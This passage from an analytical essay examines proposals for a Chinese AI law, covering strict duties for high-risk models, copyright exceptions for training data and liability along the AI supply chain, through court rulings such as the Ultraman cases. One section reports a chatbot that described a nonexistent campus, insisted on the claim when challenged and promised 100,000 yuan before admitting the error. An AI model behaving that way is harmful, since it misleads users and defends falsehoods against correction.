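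Dai Xin of Peking University, interviewed alongside Zhi, suggests that a short law could avoid being empty if it were built from two frameworks. One would direct everyone in the industry to the social values and interests that matter most, and the other would set out who decides each kind of question and by what procedure. The first may well remain vague, but the second could give companies some certainty even while the technical standards keep changing, because they would know which authority to approach and what steps to follow.

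Cheng's single assessment procedure would fit easily into Dai's second framework. Zhi, too, would move algorithm filing, transparency rules and safety assessment from departmental rules to a higher legal level when the time is right. On procedure, Zhi and Cheng disagree more about how soon a general AI law should provide a firmer legal basis than about what should eventually have one.

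## Duties, training data and liability under an AI law

Cheng Ying's essay in the symposium by 杨 and colleagues also makes six proposals for an AI law, covering the scope of strict duties, state support for industry, training data, liability, small companies and coordination between regulators. Cheng presents all six as ways to promote development, so they contain much more about helping AI companies than about protecting people AI might harm.

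### Strict duties for a few companies, help for the rest

Cheng wants the law to define "high-risk AI" and "foundation models" and reserve strict duties for them, leaving companies with low-risk products less to do. The definitions would take account of a system's use, technical ability and number of users. Cheng argues that identical rules for everyone would further slow Chinese companies, which are still catching up with the leaders.

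Cheng cites the EU's AI Act, which places most of its duties on high-risk systems, and an American executive order then in force. Cheng says the order required disclosure only for models more capable than GPT-4 and largely did not affect those already on the market. A threshold at that level would cover many models today, so a Chinese law would need an easy way to adjust it.

The second proposal is industrial support. Cheng lists three weaknesses: a lack of original theory, fragile supply chains and continuing pressure from the United States. The proposed remedies include public money for basic technology and key hardware, larger tax deductions for research, tax relief for venture capital and procurement policies that steer investors towards the weak points. The government could do much of this without an AI law, and Cheng does not explain what a statute would add.

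Small companies would get extra relief because they have less computing power and data and find it harder to recruit. Inquiries also found that they generally knew little about the existing rules. Cheng warns that treating all companies equally can favor large ones. The law would simplify filing for small companies, ask them for fewer details, and make regulatory sandboxes and tests more affordable. A small company can still run a dangerous system, but Cheng's examples reduce paperwork and fees without excusing anyone from paying for harm.

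Finally, the law should allow for a coordinating body, since no existing regulator covers all the fields in which people use general-purpose models. Cheng mentions the European AI Office and Spain's new AI agency as examples but does not say which Chinese body should coordinate. Naming one would have meant taking sides between MIIT and other regulators such as the CAC.

### Training on copyrighted works

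According to Cheng's inquiries, Chinese developers trained their large models mostly on foreign open-source datasets. Chinese datasets drew mainly on local government portals and major news sites, and copyright largely kept out better material, such as commercial data and the papers in CNKI (中国知网), a large academic database. Cheng considers American, European and Japanese rules on training data more open and wants the AI law to make a "breakthrough".

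In a footnote, Cheng gives an example of a suitable test. A developer could train a model on someone else's copyrighted work, without permission and without payment, if the use met three conditions:

- it is a transformative use of the original work;
- it does not affect the normal use of the work;
- it does not unreasonably harm the copyright owner's lawful interests.

The author's right of attribution (署名权), the right to be named as author, would survive.

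The second and third conditions already appear in Article 24 of China's Copyright Law, which lists the uses that need neither permission nor payment. AI training is not on the list. The new element is "transformative", which Cheng does not define. Training turns pictures into a model's numerical settings, which looks like a transformation, but the model may then produce pictures that compete with the originals. A court that considered only the training could rule differently from one that also considered the output. Attribution is also a practical problem, because a model may learn from millions of works and Cheng does not say where the authors' names would go.

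Unlicensed training is legally risky at present. 叶, 赵 and 陆 (2026), in a review for the law firm Han Kun, think that storing and analysing works on a server for training may well infringe the right of reproduction. Hu Kaizhong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argues that most AI training in China fails the legal standard for fair use and that copyright owners need stronger protection (reported in MLex's *Chinese scholar challenges AI industry's fair-use defense in copyright debate*, 2026). If Hu is right, Cheng's exception would remove a right that owners now have without giving them anything in return.

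In August 2026 He Bo told 袁 and 赵 that China might eventually have to amend the Copyright Law and widen fair use. He does not propose a test. The list in Article 24 ends with other cases provided for in laws and State Council regulations, so an AI law might also widen fair use, but a departmental rule could not.

A month later, on 7 September, the Supreme People's Court published 24 articles of guidance, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), but declined to decide whether training is fair use. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that this is a judicial policy document, which guides courts in applying existing law and creates no new law. The drafters found no consensus on fair use in training, according to *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (姜, 2026), an account of the drafting in the courts' own newspaper. They plan to guide judges through reference cases first.

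The court was more definite about personal information. A developer may generally train on information that people have lawfully made public, within a reasonable scope, unless those people clearly refuse. The developer needs consent where the law requires it because the use would have a major effect on the person. Cheng had also asked for looser limits on using data for new purposes, so the courts have moved partly toward Cheng's position.

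### Dividing liability along the supply chain

Cheng describes an AI supply chain that runs from data suppliers and creators, through the companies that process text, images and sound, to distribution platforms and users. Cheng says that legislation tends to put liability on the service provider, which often has little control over the technology. Cheng therefore argues that the AI law should divide liability between the developer of a foundation model and those who build on it, and specify what users are responsible for. It should also create a safe harbor and exempt open-source models.

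Cheng does not say how large each party's share should be. The law schools' draft, which Cheng helped write, is clearer, but it may not help service providers much. Zhang Linghan explains in the same symposium that whoever builds on a foundation model would be legally responsible, while the model's provider would owe only an appropriate duty of care.

The safe harbor would follow a rule that already protects online platforms. Under Article 1195 of the Civil Code, a platform that receives a valid notice about a user's unlawful upload can avoid liability by promptly removing the upload. The main objection is that generative AI works differently. Sun Haoliang's *规则转译* (2026), a commentary in *Legal Daily*, points out that a platform stores the uploaded picture, so the owner can send a link and the platform can delete the file. A model makes the picture on request, so there is no stored copy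 to find beforehand, and deleting one output does not stop the model from making another.

The Supreme People's Court has adapted the rule to meet this objection. The notice must contain initial evidence and the complainant's identity, and Sun reads the text as no longer requiring a web address. The provider must then stop generating the unlawful content and, if a user deliberately provoked it, block the prompts. This is harder than deleting a file, because a user can describe a famous character without naming it.

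It is also narrower than Cheng's proposal. For content that a model generates by itself, the article on notices covers reputation, privacy and other personality rights, while copyright has a separate article. According to 人民法院报's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), judges in copyright cases should weigh the type of service, the source of the training data, each party's involvement, its precautions and its profits. A provider that acts on a notice has a good argument against liability under these factors, but could still be found liable.

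Waiting for a notice does not always protect a provider either. 姜 reports that the court's judicial committee would not rule out using Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which makes a provider jointly liable if it knew or should have known of a user's infringement and failed to act. The committee believed that companies that take the profits must also accept the liability.

Han Xuzhi defends the exemption for open-source models in the symposium, arguing that developers who publish a model for free cannot effectively control what others do with it, and that extra duties would discourage them from publishing. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University makes much the same argument in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026).

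The main weakness of this argument is that the developer controlled the training data and the decision to publish. If a model can draw a protected character because its developer trained it on unlicensed pictures, later users did not cause that. An exemption could leave the copyright owner with nobody to sue except a small company or an anonymous user. The Supreme People's Court has set conditions that partly address this. Judges may clear someone who offers free, open-source code modules and has disclosed their functions and security risks. In other cases, judges weigh the licence, the safety measures and the amount of disclosure. It is unclear whether a "code module" includes a complete trained model.

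### The Ultraman rulings and the chatbot's promise

He Bo says that Chinese courts have no common standard for AI infringement and decide case by case, while companies settle most disputes through the market. A court has to check both what went into a model and what came out. He Bo considers it unsettled whether a company is liable if the input was lawful but the output closely resembles an existing work.

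The usual examples are two lawsuits that the holder of the Chinese rights to Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, brought against two AI companies.

The Guangzhou Internet Court ruled on 8 February 2024 against a company whose service drew Ultraman when users typed the name. The court found that the company had infringed the rights of reproduction and adaptation, ordered it to block such output and awarded 10,000 yuan, according to Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*. It set out three duties of care for service providers: to provide a complaints channel, warn users of the risks and label AI content prominently. Jiang and Wu (2024), in *The world’s first case involving a generative artificial intelligence*, add that the court shifted the burden of proof on causation to the company. 袁 and 赵 quote the end of the judgment, where the court warns against overloading service providers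 while the industry is young.

The defendant in Hangzhou ran a platform where users could upload pictures and train a LoRA, a small add-on that teaches an image model a particular subject. China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025) describes a section of the platform's home page called "IP Works". On 25 September 2024, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that the platform had contributed to its users' infringement but had not infringed directly. According to Song and Wang, the standard was that the platform knew or should have known what its users were doing and did not take effective action. Hogan Lovells reports that the claimant asked for 300,000 yuan and received 30,000. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the ruling in December 2024.

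Both companies lost, so the results of the two cases differ less than 袁 and 赵 suggest when they describe very similar conduct with very different results. The facts also differed. In Guangzhou a user only had to type a name, while in Hangzhou users supplied the pictures and trained the add-on, so it makes sense to treat the Hangzhou users as the direct infringers.

A Shanghai case supports this reading. A user had trained an add-on to draw Medusa, a character from the series *Battle Through the Heavens*, and shared the images. OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025) reports that the court ordered the user to pay 50,000 yuan and cleared the platform, which had complied with its takedown obligations. Ma and colleagues see a consensus that platforms do not infringe directly when users supply the data and prompts, and that they need not screen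 everything in advance. He Bo's complaint is still fair for services like the one in Guangzhou, where the user supplies only a few words.

The third well-known case is about false information. On 29 June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated the claim and offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It admitted the mistake only after Liang showed it the university's admissions information, and then suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan. According to 浙江法治报 (2026), the court held that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot make a binding promise, and that the chatbot's words did not count as the company's own.

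The remaining question was whether the company was liable for the error. The court treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without being at fault, but for a service, the user had to show both fault and harm. A later report in 浙江法治报 (2026) describes the provider's duties to warn users clearly about the system's limits and to use the industry's usual technical measures to improve accuracy. The company had done both, and Liang had suffered no harm to a legal right. The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

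This doesn't give companies general immunity for false output. 姜 mentions another case, in which a court held a provider liable after its AI invented criminal charges.

### Who should have to prove fault

He Bo uses self-driving cars to explain why victims find it hard to win in court. After a crash, the owner blames the system and the manufacturer blames the owner for not taking over in time. Neither version is easy to prove, and He Bo gives this as one reason few AI cases have reached trial.

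He Bo says that people in the industry and the legal profession are discussing a reversed burden of proof, under which an AI service provider would be liable unless it proved that its system was not at fault. He explains the idea and the problem behind it but does not plainly say that China should adopt it, so it should not count as his proposal or the center's.

*网络版权保护与转化运用的协同机制研究* (胡 and 王, 2026) proposes a tiered presumption of fault for online copyright disputes. By contrast, Wu's *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* argues that AI cases should generally stay under fault-based liability, and that calling an activity "high-risk" is not enough to justify liability without fault. Wu's argument does not rule out a reversed burden of proof, under which a company that can show it took proper care is still not liable. But nobody fully understands how a large model reaches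 its output, so even a careful company might be unable to show this.

In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court made ordinary fault the default basis for liability, so the claimant normally has to prove fault. Courts may presume fault only where a law provides for it. A general reversal of the burden of proof would therefore probably need a new statute, and an AI law would be an obvious place for it.

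The court did respond to the problem of evidence. Zhao notes that a developer that denies copyright infringement may have to produce its training records and data sources. Sun adds that if a company withholds electronic data without good reason, a judge may presume the other side's claim is true. These rules give victims some of the help that a reversed burden of proof would, but a company that hands over its records does not have to prove its innocence.

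### Who pays for one infringing picture

Suppose a small company sells an image service built on another company's model. A user types the name of a copyrighted character, receives a recognisable picture and posts it online. The copyright owner wants compensation.

| Approach | Image service | Model developer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng's scheme | Protected if it acts promptly on a notice; otherwise may pay | Pays whatever share the law sets; exempt if the model is open-source | Answers for the user's own conduct |
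| Guangzhou ruling | Pays as a direct infringer if it neglected its duties of care | Outside the ruling | Outside the ruling |
| Hangzhou ruling | Pays as a contributor if it knew or should have known and did too little | Outside the ruling | The direct infringer, so may also have to pay |
| Reversed burden | Pays unless it proves that it was not at fault | Depends on whether the law covers developers too | Depends on the user's own conduct |

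The example is closest to the Guangzhou case, because the user only typed a name. Under the Hangzhou approach, the owner's chances would depend more on how famous the character is, because a provider could hardly claim ignorance about Ultraman but could about a character from an obscure comic.

Cheng's scheme is the most favourable to the image service, but it could leave the copyright owner without compensation. The service is not liable until someone sends it a notice, and the user may be impossible to find. The developer might have to pay, but Cheng does not say when, and an open-source developer would pay nothing. Cheng's copyright test would not solve this problem, because it determines whether the training was lawful, not who must compensate the owner for the picture.

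If the burden of proof were reversed, the result would depend on what counts as fault. If fault means missing warnings, filters or complaint channels, the image service can use its own records to show what it did, and the reversal changes little. If fault means careless selection of training data, the service may lose simply because the developer has the records.

Cheng wants to lighten the service provider's load because it has little control over the model. Reversing the burden of proof would add to that load, most of all for companies like this one. A law could avoid the conflict by reversing the burden only for the developer, which chose the data and kept the records, and giving the image service a safe harbor. Neither Cheng nor He Bo has proposed this.
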